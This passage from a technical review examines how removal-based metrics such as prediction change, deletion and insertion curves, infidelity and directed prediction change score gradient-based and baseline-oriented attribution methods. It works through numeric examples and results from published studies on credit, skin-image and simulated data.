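Few models meet the theorem's conditions. Ancona and colleagues examined five baseline-oriented methods: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, and two methods that pass the score backwards through the network, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. They state in Proposition 4 that these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

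One half of the proof is short because all five methods return wᵢxᵢ on a linear model with a zero baseline. The other half uses the fact that an attribution has only one number per feature. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), removing either feature, or both, lowers the output by 1. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires the attributions (1, 1), which add up to 2, but Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 1, so no attributions can satisfy both.

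A neural network can behave almost linearly. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to judge whether film reviews were positive. They removed random sets of words and compared the change in the output with the sum of the words' attributions. The correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size, and all the attribution methods performed equally well. They concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. On their other networks the methods differed, and none kept a perfect correlation at every size.

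The second half of the proof needs features that interact, but a model can be nonlinear without interactions. Take x₁² + 1.5x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both return (1, 1.5), which satisfies Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 although the model isn't linear. Gradient times input returns (2, 1.5), which ranks the features in the wrong order. Theorem 1 therefore covers additive models, in which the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, for methods that measure the actual difference in score. Hama and colleagues reach the same result from a formula for the area, which shows that the area on an additive model is largest when features are ordered from highest to lowest contribution.

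They also extend it to any strictly increasing function of an additive model. The important example is logistic regression, where the logit is linear but the probability is not. Suppose two features each add 2 to the logit, starting from 0. The probability is 0.98 with both features, 0.88 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one feature lowers the probability by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48, so Sensitivity-n fails on the probability scale. The order of contributions is still optimal, because a lower logit always means a lower probability. This covers the linear models that Iselborn and colleagues tested.

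When features interact in other ways, even removing them in order of their exact Shapley values can give a smaller mean drop than another order. Hama and colleagues constructed a family of three-feature cases that includes this one. Removing feature 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers the score by 3, 2 or 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap, so removing both lowers it by 3.5 instead of 5, and there are no other interactions. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Removing the features in that order gives cumulative drops of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, with a mean of 3.67. Removing feature 3 before feature 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, with a mean of 3.83. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many orders of removal, while the curve uses only one. Hama and colleagues don't regard this result as an error in either measure.

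No theorem guarantees that baseline-oriented methods score best on a deep network. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for deep networks.

### When the gradient scores well

If every feature has the same positive displacement, the contributions are the slopes multiplied by a constant, so the gradient's order is the best one. Displacements of the same sign and similar size are usually good enough. The choice of baseline largely decides whether the inputs meet this condition. The table uses the same four-feature model and inputs A and B as before, but varies the baseline value of all four features. Each entry is the mean drop averaged over A and B.

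| Baseline | Order of contributions | Gradient's order | Random order (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.25 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.25 | −7.5 | −6.25 |

The gradient is (4, 3, 2, 1) in all three rows, but its score depends on the baseline. When the baseline is at the bottom of the features' range, no feature's value can be below it, so the gradient beats a random order. The gradient does worse than random when the baseline is at the top.

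Text models can satisfy the condition exactly. Suppose a linear model represents each word by 1 if it occurs in the document and 0 if it doesn't, and the evaluator removes a word by setting it to 0. Every word in the document then has a displacement of 1, so its contribution equals its slope. The evaluator should rank only the words that occur, because removing an absent word doesn't change the prediction.

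Many text models use a different representation, TF-IDF, in which a word's value is higher the more often it occurs in the document and the fewer other documents contain it. These values are never negative, so with a baseline of zero the slopes and contributions have the same signs, but they can still rank the words differently. For example, a word with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.3, while a word with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.4 contributes 0.8.

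LIME does better than the gradient in this case. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) showed in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, on a linear model, LIME scores each word at about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value. The constant is above 1 because TF-IDF values are normalised, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. Since the constant is the same for every word, LIME approximately ranks words by contribution. The derivation assumes a document with many distinct words and gives every altered copy of it equal weight, but its result also matched experiments with LIME's default settings. Because LIME approximates this ranking, a high prediction-change score for LIME on text would be poor evidence that the test can recognise good local explanations.

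### Ranking by magnitude

Some evaluators rank features by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign. Sarpong and Commey describe removal tests this way. A recent example is *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for the image model VMamba. Its evaluation sums each pixel's attributions over the colour channels, takes the absolute value, and replaces pixels in both descending and ascending order of that value.

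Ranking by magnitude does not by itself raise the gradient's average score. All four slopes in the example are positive, so the gradient's order and its average of 0 stay the same. Ranking the contributions (−4, 3, −2, 1) by magnitude puts the features in the same order as the gradient does, so the contributions lose their advantage and now score −2.5 at A and 2.5 at B.

The gradient does beat a random order if the evaluator also explains whichever class the model predicts. Suppose a negative score means the other class. At A the evaluator then tracks −s(x), which starts at 2, and the contributions to it are (4, −3, 2, −1), the same as at B. Removing features by the size of their slopes gives a mean drop of 2.5 at both inputs, compared with 1.25 for a random order and 4.25 for the signed contributions. The gradient does better than random because features with large weights usually determine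 the predicted class, so their contributions to that class tend to be positive.

Another option is to ignore the direction of each change and add up the sizes. The change at each step then has size |wᵢ| · |uᵢ|, and the gradient scores higher than a random order on average as long as the sizes of the displacements are unrelated to the weights. In the example it scores 7.5 at both inputs, against 6.25 for a random order. However, the test then can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so a gradient with every sign reversed would get the same score. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison because taking the absolute value hides this distinction. Iselborn and colleagues instead keep the signs and correct for the direction in which each feature moves.

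Hama and colleagues sensibly suggest matching the ranking to the quantity the evaluator tracks. They use signed attributions when they track the prediction. They prefer absolute values when they track the model's error, because a feature can matter for accuracy whether it pushes predictions up or down.

### Right order, wrong numbers

The second problem with prediction change is that it ignores the sizes of the attributions, which affects baseline-oriented methods as much as local ones. At B, where the contributions are (4, −3, 2, −1), the exactly correct gradient scores 2.5. The list (1000, 1, 3, 2) scores 4.25, the best possible result, although it exaggerates x₁ by a factor of 250 and has the wrong signs for x₂ and x₄.

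Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, took one attribution map for a bird photograph and changed its values in several ways that preserved the ranking of the pixels. Some of the maps were diffuse and others concentrated on a small spot, so a viewer might draw different conclusions about what the model relied on. All of them had identical deletion and insertion scores.

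The deletion and insertion scores don't measure calibration, so Gomez and colleagues proposed supplementing them with a measure that does. In a perfectly calibrated map, an area with twice the attribution of another has twice the effect on the model's score. They remove areas in the usual order and compute the correlation between each area's attribution and the change in the model's score when that area is removed. For five attribution methods on an image classifier, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.57. When they started from a blurred image and restored the areas instead, the correlations were between −0.12 and −0.04.

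A correlation still misses some errors, since multiplying all the attributions by 1,000 doesn't change it. The gradient also still scores no better on average than a random order in the four-feature example, where the correlation between the slopes and the drops is −0.42 at A and 0.42 at B, which again averages 0.

Checking that the attributions add up to s(x) − s(b) would catch the exaggerated list at B, but it is a weak test of how the method divides the total. For example, the list (2, 0, 0, 0) has the correct sum at B but gets every contribution wrong. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this check trivially.

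The sizes of the attributions can even be meaningless without lowering the score. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce attributions that maximise the area under the insertion curve. During training, they convert the attributions into probabilities of selecting each feature, using a formula that depends only on the differences between attributions, so adding 100 to every attribution would leave the probabilities, the ranking and the final score unchanged. A user therefore can't tell from the sign of an attribution in such a map whether the feature is evidence for or against the class.

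## What happens when real models and methods are scored this way?

Iselborn and colleagues used prediction change to compare attribution methods on two linear models and two deep networks. Their results mostly match the theory for linear models. Methods that measure contributions from a baseline get the highest scores, and the gradient scores about the same as random numbers.

### Credit records and skin images

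The first dataset, HELOC (Home Equity Line of Credit), contains credit records labelled by whether the borrower repaid. Iselborn and colleagues dropped the three features with the most missing values and then every record that still had gaps, which left 8,290 records with 20 features each. The second dataset, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains 77,227 photographs of skin lesions, about 80 percent of them benign, and the task is to recognise the malignant ones. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each dataset. The credit network has seven hidden layers, and the image network is InceptionV1, an established image classifier.

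Both credit models are right about 73 percent of the time. On the skin images, the network is right 88 percent of the time and the linear model 69 percent, which is worse than always answering "benign". Its low accuracy doesn't rule it out for this purpose, since an explanation can be faithful to an inaccurate model.

Three of the seven attribution methods are new to this report. DeepLiftSHAP approximates Shapley values by comparing the network's activations for the input with those for a sample of reference inputs. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the input. For comparison, Iselborn and colleagues added random numbers and, for images, edge detectors that don't use the model. They tested 4,744 combinations of method, setting and model.

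| Method | Group | Settings per model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | baseline-oriented | 8 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | baseline-oriented | 24 |
| Gradient | local | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | local | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | local | 5 |
| VarGrad | local | 5 |
| LIME | local | 729 (credit), 1,536 (images) |
| Random numbers | reference | 2 |
| Edge detection | reference | 16 (images only) |

LIME accounts for about 95 percent of the combinations, so the large total provides little evidence about the other methods. The gradient has only one setting, so it has one result per model.

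Iselborn and colleagues conclude that the baseline-oriented methods did better than the others on all four models, while the gradient did only marginally better than random numbers. The theory predicts this result for the linear models. One of the two random references uses the same list of random numbers for every input, so its removal order never changes, as with a linear model's gradient.

The linear experiments also contain fewer separate comparisons than the list of methods suggests. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so SmoothGrad averages identical slopes and returns the gradient. Guided Backpropagation also returns the gradient, because a linear model has no hidden layers where the method could discard anything. VarGrad scores every feature zero because the slopes don't vary, so its removal order is arbitrary.

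The baseline-oriented methods' lead may not extend to the deep image model. Iselborn and colleagues report these results only as plots. For three of the models, the plot of all methods has about the same scale as the separate plots for Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP. For the deep image model, the scale for all methods runs to 0.15 but the separate scales stop at 0.03, so some other method seems to have scored higher at its best setting. LIME is a plausible candidate, because its image version also replaces parts of the picture and fits its attributions to the resulting changes in the score.

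The whiskers in the box plots mark each method's best and worst settings, and a method with 1,536 settings has many more chances of an extreme result than one with five. The boxes don't show how much the results vary between inputs. Each dataset has only one trained network, so retraining might change the order of methods with similar scores. Both tasks have two classes, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to other data.

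Some of the spread in results within Integrated Gradients comes from mismatched baselines. Iselborn and colleagues computed it from four baselines (the minimum, mean, median and maximum of each feature), but the removal test always moved features to the mean. On a linear model, the best possible result is guaranteed only when the two baselines match.

### Dropping the input multiplication

Integrated Gradients both averages the slopes and multiplies by the feature's displacement, so comparing it with the gradient tests two changes at once. To isolate the multiplication, Iselborn and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with a version that uses the average slope, zᵢ, alone as the attribution. Both versions use the same model, path and slopes.

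In the four-feature model from the previous section, leaving out the multiplication turns the contributions into the gradient, so the mean drop over inputs A and B falls from 3 to 0.

The version without the multiplication also scored lower on all four trained models, two linear models and two neural networks, and DeepLiftSHAP showed the same pattern. This confirms the algebra for the linear models and shows that multiplying by the displacement also raises the score for the neural networks, where no theorem guarantees it.

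However, they don't prove that prediction change undervalues correct local explanations of neural networks. The average slope zᵢ is not the slope at the input unless the model is linear. In the earlier one-feature network whose score levels off, the slope at x = 2 is 0 and the contribution is 1, but zᵢ is 0.5. Iselborn and colleagues call the version without the multiplication "pseudo-local", which fits because on a curved function it may be neither a correct slope nor a correct contribution.

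### The 2015 comparison of heatmaps

The gradient had already done badly on this kind of test in 2015, when Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap by region perturbation. This method fills small squares of an image with random colours, starting with the most relevant squares. The first heatmap showed the size of the gradient at each pixel. The second came from deconvolution, which runs a network's operations roughly in reverse to find the patterns behind an output. The third came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the pixels layer by layer. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP.

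The images came from ILSVRC2012, which shows mostly objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. One network classified the ILSVRC2012 images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. LRP had the largest area over the perturbation curve on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. The gradient was worse than a random order on SUN397 but better than one on MIT Places, at least initially.

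Samek and colleagues attribute the SUN397 result to the network not having been trained on SUN397 photographs, which left its function poorly shaped in that part of the input space. If this is right, the gradient may have accurately described a function that behaves erratically there.

Samek and colleagues plotted the areas without listing their values, but they listed the average file sizes of the heatmaps as a rough measure of complexity. Saved as PNG images, the LRP heatmaps averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes, the deconvolution heatmaps 164 to 167 and the gradient heatmaps 177 to 183. The researchers treat low complexity as a secondary sign of quality, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a blank heatmap would have the smallest file.

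This experiment doesn't isolate the difference between slopes and contributions, because the gradient heatmaps had no signs. They ranked regions with steep slopes highly whether those regions supported the class or counted against it, while LRP distinguished the two. The missing signs can't fully explain the gradient's lower score, because the deconvolution heatmaps also discarded negative evidence and still scored better than the gradient. It is also unclear how much signs would have helped, since replacing a pixel with a random colour can raise or lower its value. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient describes movement in one particular direction, whereas they were looking for regions where almost any change would damage the prediction.

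A later proof connects the 2015 comparison with the input-multiplication test. Ancona and colleagues showed that ε-LRP, one of the versions Samek and colleagues used, is equivalent to gradient times input if the stabilising constant ε is negligible and the network's only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, which turns negative values into zero and leaves others unchanged. To the extent that the 2015 networks met these conditions, the ε-LRP and gradient heatmaps differed only in the multiplication by the input and in how they treated signs and colour channels.

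### Simulations with known effects

Replacing features with baseline values or random colours can produce inputs unlike any the model has seen. The gradient's low scores might partly reflect the model's unusual outputs on such inputs. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers write the function that generates the data, so they know each feature's contribution and can compare attributions with it without replacing any features.

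Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. The output for each map was the sum of 458 piecewise linear functions, one per grid point, each equal to zero at zero. Each function's value is therefore its grid point's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained 99 percent of the variation in the output, so the known contributions should be nearly right for the network too.

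On the test maps, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The averages for the gradient and SmoothGrad were almost zero, probably because of the same cancellation as in prediction change. The temperatures are deviations from an average, so the value at each grid point is as likely to be negative as positive. The cancellation is only approximate because the functions in this experiment are nonlinear.

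The gradient looks better when all the relevant features lie on the same side of the baseline. In the benchmark of circular and square frames described earlier, every pixel in a frame is 1, every other pixel is 0, and the baseline is a blank image. When Mamalakis and colleagues explained an image in which the squares covered more area, the gradient was noisy but mostly positive on the squares and mostly negative on the circle, which matches the true contributions. But they warn that the gradient isn't directly comparable with their answer key. In their examples, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 with the key, and a version of LRP that combines two rules reached 0.8 to 0.9.

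The gradient can be one of the worst methods or one of the best, depending on the question. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) found this in two simulations. In the first, 12 features had separate effects that added up to the output. Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks on such data and, for each feature, measured the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test inputs. For continuous features, the correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad scattered around zero, while Integrated Gradients and methods based on Shapley values came close to the true effects.

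For linear effects, this measurement makes the result unavoidable. If the output rises by 2 for each unit of a feature, the correct slope is 2 at every input, but the contribution grows with the feature's value. A constant slope can't correlate with the contribution, so even a gradient that matched the true slope exactly would have done no better. Any correlation measured here comes from the trained network's small errors.

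In the second simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the output. For each input, Koenen and Wright checked whether the ten attributions largest in magnitude belonged to those features. The gradient identified them almost perfectly when the effects were linear or the features were categorical, even in networks trained on little data. Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline did much worse. One likely reason is that a feature close to its mean has a contribution close to zero, however much the model relies on it in general. With nonlinear effects and plenty of training data, a method based on Shapley values did better than the gradient.

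The simulations with separate effects leave out interactions between features, and Koenen and Wright's also leave out correlated features. Even so, they make it unlikely that the gradient performs poorly only because removing features creates strange inputs.

### Is a low score the right answer?

There is a good argument that the gradient deserves its low score on prediction change. Samek and colleagues distinguish "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image" from what change would make the image look more or less like a car to the classifier. Gradients show the second, so in their view a gradient doesn't, strictly speaking, explain the decision. Ancona and colleagues also treat these as separate tasks. They consider gradients useful for finding changes that alter the output, such as the tiny ones that fool image classifiers, and argue that an evaluator has to define the goal of an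 explanation before testing it.

Ancona and colleagues found that even two baseline-oriented methods can serve different goals. They removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, once in the order given by occlusion and once in the order given by Integrated Gradients. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that occlusion is better at finding pixels that matter individually and Integrated Gradients is better at finding pixels that matter together.

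This defence holds for anyone who wants to know what contributed to a prediction. A user who read the gradient as a list of the features that produced the prediction could be badly misled, and the low prediction-change score is a fair warning of that. Iselborn and colleagues don't dispute this. They still use prediction change for baseline-oriented methods, and object to it only as a test of how well an attribution describes the model's local behaviour.

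However, the defence doesn't show that the gradient is unfaithful to the model. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that it addresses "a slightly different problem", but they rank it below LRP as an explanation of the classifier's decision. That ranking is reasonable if "explanation" means a list of contributions, though it doesn't measure how accurately each method describes the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness can only be judged against a definite claim, and that a list of attributions isn't one. The same list could be read as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of features or a selection of the most important ones.

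Credit decisions can require both kinds of information. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the features. This division requires information about contributions, and a removal test that moves features towards the reference applicant's values would suit it. But the reasons are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short so that they can improve.

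The feature that contributes most to a low score may not be the one that raises the score most when each is improved by the same amount. In the earlier loan model, income has a slope of 0.5 and credit history a slope of 0.3. Suppose an applicant is 0.2 below average in income and 1 below average in credit history. Compared with the average applicant, this person's score is 0.1 lower because of income and 0.3 lower because of credit history, so credit history is the main reason for the low score. But raising income by 0.1 would add 0.05 to the score, while the same rise in credit history would add 0.03.

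The defence also doesn't help someone who wants slopes and needs to check them. When a correct gradient and random numbers score about the same, prediction change can't be used to detect a programming error that scrambles the gradient, or as a sound basis for choosing how much noise to use in SmoothGrad.

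## Can a metric be built that judges local methods correctly?

A slope predicts how much a small change in a feature will move the score, so a fair test of a local method would compare that prediction with how much the score actually moves. Shanklin and colleagues call metrics of this kind tests of correspondence. They class the area over the perturbation curve as a test of dependence, which checks only whether disturbing the top features moves the score. Several correspondence metrics exist, but some share prediction change's bias against slopes.

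### Correlating attributions with score changes

The oldest of these metrics measures how nearly a method satisfies Sensitivity-n. For random sets S of n features, Ancona and colleagues computed the correlation between

Σ aᵢ over i in S  and  s(x) − s(x with the features in S at baseline)

For each input, they drew 100 sets of n features, with n ranging from one to about 80 percent of all features, and averaged the correlations over roughly a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion had the highest correlation for single features, as its definition guarantees, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew.

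Bhatt, Weller and Moura's faithfulness correlation is the same calculation at one fixed n. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses it under the name "fidelity".

Ancona and colleagues were right to apply their test only to baseline-oriented methods, because a sum of slopes doesn't predict a score change. In the four-feature model used earlier, with slopes (4, 3, 2, 1), the gradient's correlations at inputs A and B cancel out for n = 1, 2 and 3, while the contributions have a correlation of 1 at both inputs.

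The evaluator has to multiply a slope by the distance the feature moves to predict how much the output will change. According to DFKI's online catalogue, some metrics in this group use the raw attributions, while others first scale them by the size of the perturbation. Whether a metric does this scaling largely determines which family of methods can do well on it.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built the multiplication into their metric. They also replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any kind of perturbation. Let I be a random list of changes, one per feature, which the evaluator subtracts from the input. The infidelity of an attribution is

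INFD = E[ (Σ Iᵢaᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

where E is the average over the random changes. The first term is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the bracket is the fall that occurs. Lower values are better.

On a linear model the actual fall is Σ wᵢIᵢ. If the changes are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

INFD = σ² · Σ (aᵢ − wᵢ)²

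which is the squared distance between the attribution and the true slopes, times a constant. The gradient gets 0 at every input, wherever the baseline is.

The table gives the values for the four-feature model with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on every feature. At A, for example, the contributions (−4, 3, −2, 1) differ from the slopes by (−8, 0, −4, 0), so their infidelity is 0.04 × 80 = 3.2. In the last column, the error is computed after multiplying each attribution by the constant that fits best.

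| Attribution | Infidelity at A | Infidelity at B | After best-fit rescaling (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All zeros | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard normal random numbers (expected) | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.9 |
| Contributions | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Gradient with every sign reversed | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

The gradient gets the best possible value, but the exactly correct contributions score worse than both random numbers and an attribution of all zeros. Infidelity with small noise is therefore as unfair to baseline-oriented methods as prediction change is to local ones. Yeh and colleagues warn about this and say that evaluators should compare the two kinds of attribution separately.

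A change of units removes the unfairness. Captum, the software library that Iselborn and colleagues used to compute infidelity, has a setting for attributions that are already multiplied by the input. It divides each input change Iᵢ by the feature's displacement from the baseline, uᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ. A contribution wᵢuᵢ then predicts an output change of wᵢuᵢ · Iᵢ/uᵢ = wᵢIᵢ, which is correct for a linear model. In the example, the contributions now get an infidelity of 0, and the gradient gets 3.2 at A and 1.6 at B. To choose the setting, the evaluator has to know whether a method's attributions are already multiplied by the input.

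### The effect of scale

Unlike prediction change, infidelity takes the sizes of the attributions into account. This is an advantage, but it means infidelity can penalise a good attribution for being in the wrong units. Suppose the attributions explain the logit while the evaluator tracks the probability, as in the experiments by Iselborn and colleagues. For small changes, the probability moves by p(1 − p) times as much as the logit, a factor of at most a quarter. At p = 0.5, the exact gradient of the logit predicts changes four times too large, so its infidelity is nine times that of an all-zero attribution.

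Rescaling solves this problem. Yeh and colleagues multiplied every attribution by its best-fitting constant before they computed infidelity, and the Python library attribench does the same. Captum offers rescaling but leaves it off by default. Rescaling also removes the advantage that all-zero attributions have over random numbers, because multiplying zeros by a constant can't improve them.

But the best constant can be negative. In the last row of the table, an attribution with every sign wrong gets a perfect 0, because multiplying it by −1 turns it into the gradient. An evaluator who cares about signs should allow only positive constants.

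Infidelity also depends on the noise level. In a linear model, it grows with the square of the noise level σ, so noise of 0.02 gives values a hundred times smaller than noise of 0.2. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses 0.02 and 50 random changes per image. Iselborn and colleagues use 0.2, on a subset of features at a time, with 640 random changes per image, so their infidelity values can't be compared with those in *FRInGe*.

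### Which slope is optimal?

Different perturbations also make different attributions optimal. Yeh and colleagues derive the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity:

a* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (s(x) − s(x − I))]

This is the least-squares solution for predicting the change in the score from the changes to the features. For a single feature, it equals E[I · (s(x) − s(x − I))] divided by E[I²].

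They then consider the case where the evaluator changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount ε. Zero infidelity requires ε · aᵢ to equal the fall in the score, so

aᵢ = [s(x) − s(x with xᵢ lowered by ε)] / ε

As ε shrinks to zero, this ratio becomes the slope at the input. The gradient is therefore the optimal attribution for any differentiable model when features are perturbed one at a time by vanishingly small amounts. Yeh and colleagues recover occlusion and Shapley values from the same metric by using other perturbations and multiplying the attributions by the input.

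Larger perturbations can make the gradient rank below other attributions even when it gives the exact local slope. The earlier one-feature network, whose score levels off at x = 1, shows how this happens. At x = 2, lowering x by 0.5 does not change the score, so the optimal attribution is 0, the true slope. Lowering x by 2 reduces the score by 1, so the optimal attribution is 0.5. If both changes are equally likely, the optimal attribution is 0.47, because larger changes count for more in a squared error.

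If the noise is instead Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the optimal attribution is the average gradient over inputs with that same noise. This follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution, and the result is SmoothGrad with its noise set to σ. On a curved model, infidelity with noise of 0.2 will therefore rate SmoothGrad with noise of 0.2 above the exact gradient. A developer can't use the metric to decide how much noise SmoothGrad should use, because the best score goes to the level that the evaluator chose.

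A gradient and a smoothed gradient can describe the same function at different scales. Yeh and colleagues use a staircase-shaped function to argue for smoothing. At the input (20, 11.9), its score is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that only the first feature matters. Yet raising the second feature to 15.9 raises the score to 18. They conclude that the gradient is unfaithful at this input, and that SmoothGrad with a very wide range of noise, which gives about (0.5, 0.5), is better. But the second feature's zero slope is correct for small moves, since the score stays at 16 while that feature is between 11 and 12. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of perturbations among the assumptions behind attributions, and summarise it as the question of which neighbourhood counts as local.

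Yeh and colleagues tested local methods over a wide neighbourhood, moving MNIST images of handwritten digits all the way to a black image with some noise added. The gradient had an infidelity of 4.12, and Integrated Gradients without its input multiplication had 2.75. Smoothing lowered these to 1.84 and 1.52, and the optimal attribution for these perturbations had 0.51. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope along the path, which predicts a long move better than the slope at the starting point does. In these experiments "local" refers to the units of the attribution, and the results don't show how well each method describes the model close to the input.

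Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people. They trained two models on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one relying on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which of the two the model had used.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
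| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimal attribution | 0.00 | 88% |

The first three are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The success of the fourth is less surprising because its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, which is what the participants had to judge. The result supports infidelity as a measure when the perturbations match the user's question, but gives little support for it as a general measure.

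### Directed prediction change

Iselborn and colleagues wanted a metric for local methods that doesn't need hundreds of random perturbations. They kept the removal procedure of prediction change and corrected each step for the direction in which the feature moves. With uᵢ for the displacement of the feature removed at step t, directed prediction change is

DPCₜ = sign(aᵢ) · sign(uᵢ) · PCₜ

where a sign is 1, −1 or 0. As before, PCₜ is negative when the score falls. The table shows what happens in a linear model when the attribution has the correct sign.

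| Slope and attribution | Feature's position | PCₜ | Product of the two signs | DPCₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above baseline | negative | +1 | negative |
| positive | below baseline | positive | −1 | negative |
| negative | above baseline | positive | −1 | negative |
| negative | below baseline | negative | +1 | negative |

The step always has size |wᵢuᵢ| and is negative if the sign is correct, positive if it is wrong. Which side of the baseline the feature lies on no longer matters.

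The published formula uses the sign of the feature's value after the replacement, instead of the sign of uᵢ as above. Iselborn and colleagues can't have meant this, because they replace features with a baseline of zero, so the sign would be 0 and every step would vanish. Their formula for infidelity uses the difference between the original and the altered input, and directed prediction change works with that same difference. A different sign convention for PCₜ also can't explain the slip in their four worked cases, mentioned earlier, because with the sign reversed, one case would still count a correct step as an error.

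### The order of removal

With this correction, the evaluator should rank features by the magnitude of their attributions rather than by their signed values. Suppose the weights are (4, −3, 2, −1) and every displacement has size 1. If the evaluator removes features from the highest attribution to the lowest, as in ordinary prediction change, the gradient's order is 4, 2, −1, −3, and the directed steps have effects of size 4, 2, 1 and 3. The feature with the second-largest effect comes last, even though the gradient is exactly right. Ranking by magnitude gives effects of size 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is the best possible order.

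The choice affects more than the gradient's result. The next table gives the area between the directed least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, averaged over the 16 inputs in which every feature is 1 or −1. The weights keep the same sizes, but their signs vary.

| Attribution | Signed order, weights (4, 3, 2, 1) | Signed order, weights (4, −3, 2, −1) | Signed order, weights (−4, −3, −2, −1) | Order of magnitude, any of these weights |
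|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Contributions | 4 | 1.6 | −4 | 0 |
| Random numbers (expected) | 3 | 0.6 | −3 | 0 |

When features are ranked by the magnitude of their attributions, directed prediction change works as intended. The gradient scores 2 at every input, while contributions and random numbers average 0.

The metric fails with the signed order. If all the weights are positive, random numbers get a better result than the exact gradient. A random attribution wrongly gives some features a negative sign. This turns each such feature's fall into a rise, but it also puts the feature at the bottom of the list, where a rise improves the result. If all the weights are negative, the gradient gets the best result, but only because the same effect now worsens the other attributions' results.

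A simpler correction would keep the signed order and multiply each step only by sign(uᵢ). In a linear model, the steps are then −wᵢ|uᵢ|. The gradient's order is best when the displacements are equal in size, and ordering by contributions or random numbers again averages 0.

Iselborn and colleagues probably ranked features by signed importance rather than by magnitude. They describe the order as descending importance, which could mean either. But they also point out that prediction change and directed prediction change can share the same runs of the model, since only the scoring differs, and this is true only if both use the same order. Contributions also did very well in their results for ordinary prediction change, and they would lose that advantage if the features were ranked by magnitude.

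The published results for the linear credit model are consistent with this. The directed values lie between about −0.0006 and 0, whereas ordinary prediction change reaches 0.008 on the same model. Ranking by magnitude should have given the gradient a clearly positive value. Iselborn and colleagues report that the gradient did best and that DeepLiftSHAP, a baseline-oriented method, often did worse than random numbers. The column for negative weights has the same ranking, and its values are all negative too. If most of the credit model's weights are negative, the gradient's lead may come partly from their signs.

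### Distances, blocks and curves

Even with the right order, the size of each directed step depends on how far the feature moves. For example, if the weights are (4, 3, 2, 1) and the features are above their baselines by 0.1, 1, 1 and 3, removing the features in the gradient's order gives steps of 0.4, 3, 2 and 3. The area between the curves is then −1.36, a score that indicates a bad attribution. Ranking the features by their contributions instead gives 1.76.

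This distortion shrinks when the evaluator averages over many inputs, if features typically lie about equally far from the baseline. Standardising the data, as Iselborn and colleagues did, helps make those typical distances similar. It doesn't help an evaluator who wants to check one explanation, and a different baseline would change the distances. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports that even for a simple linear model, the method that scores best on the deletion or insertion curve depends on which common baseline is used. Dividing each step by |uᵢ| would remove the distortion for linear models, but the ratio is undefined when a feature equals its baseline.

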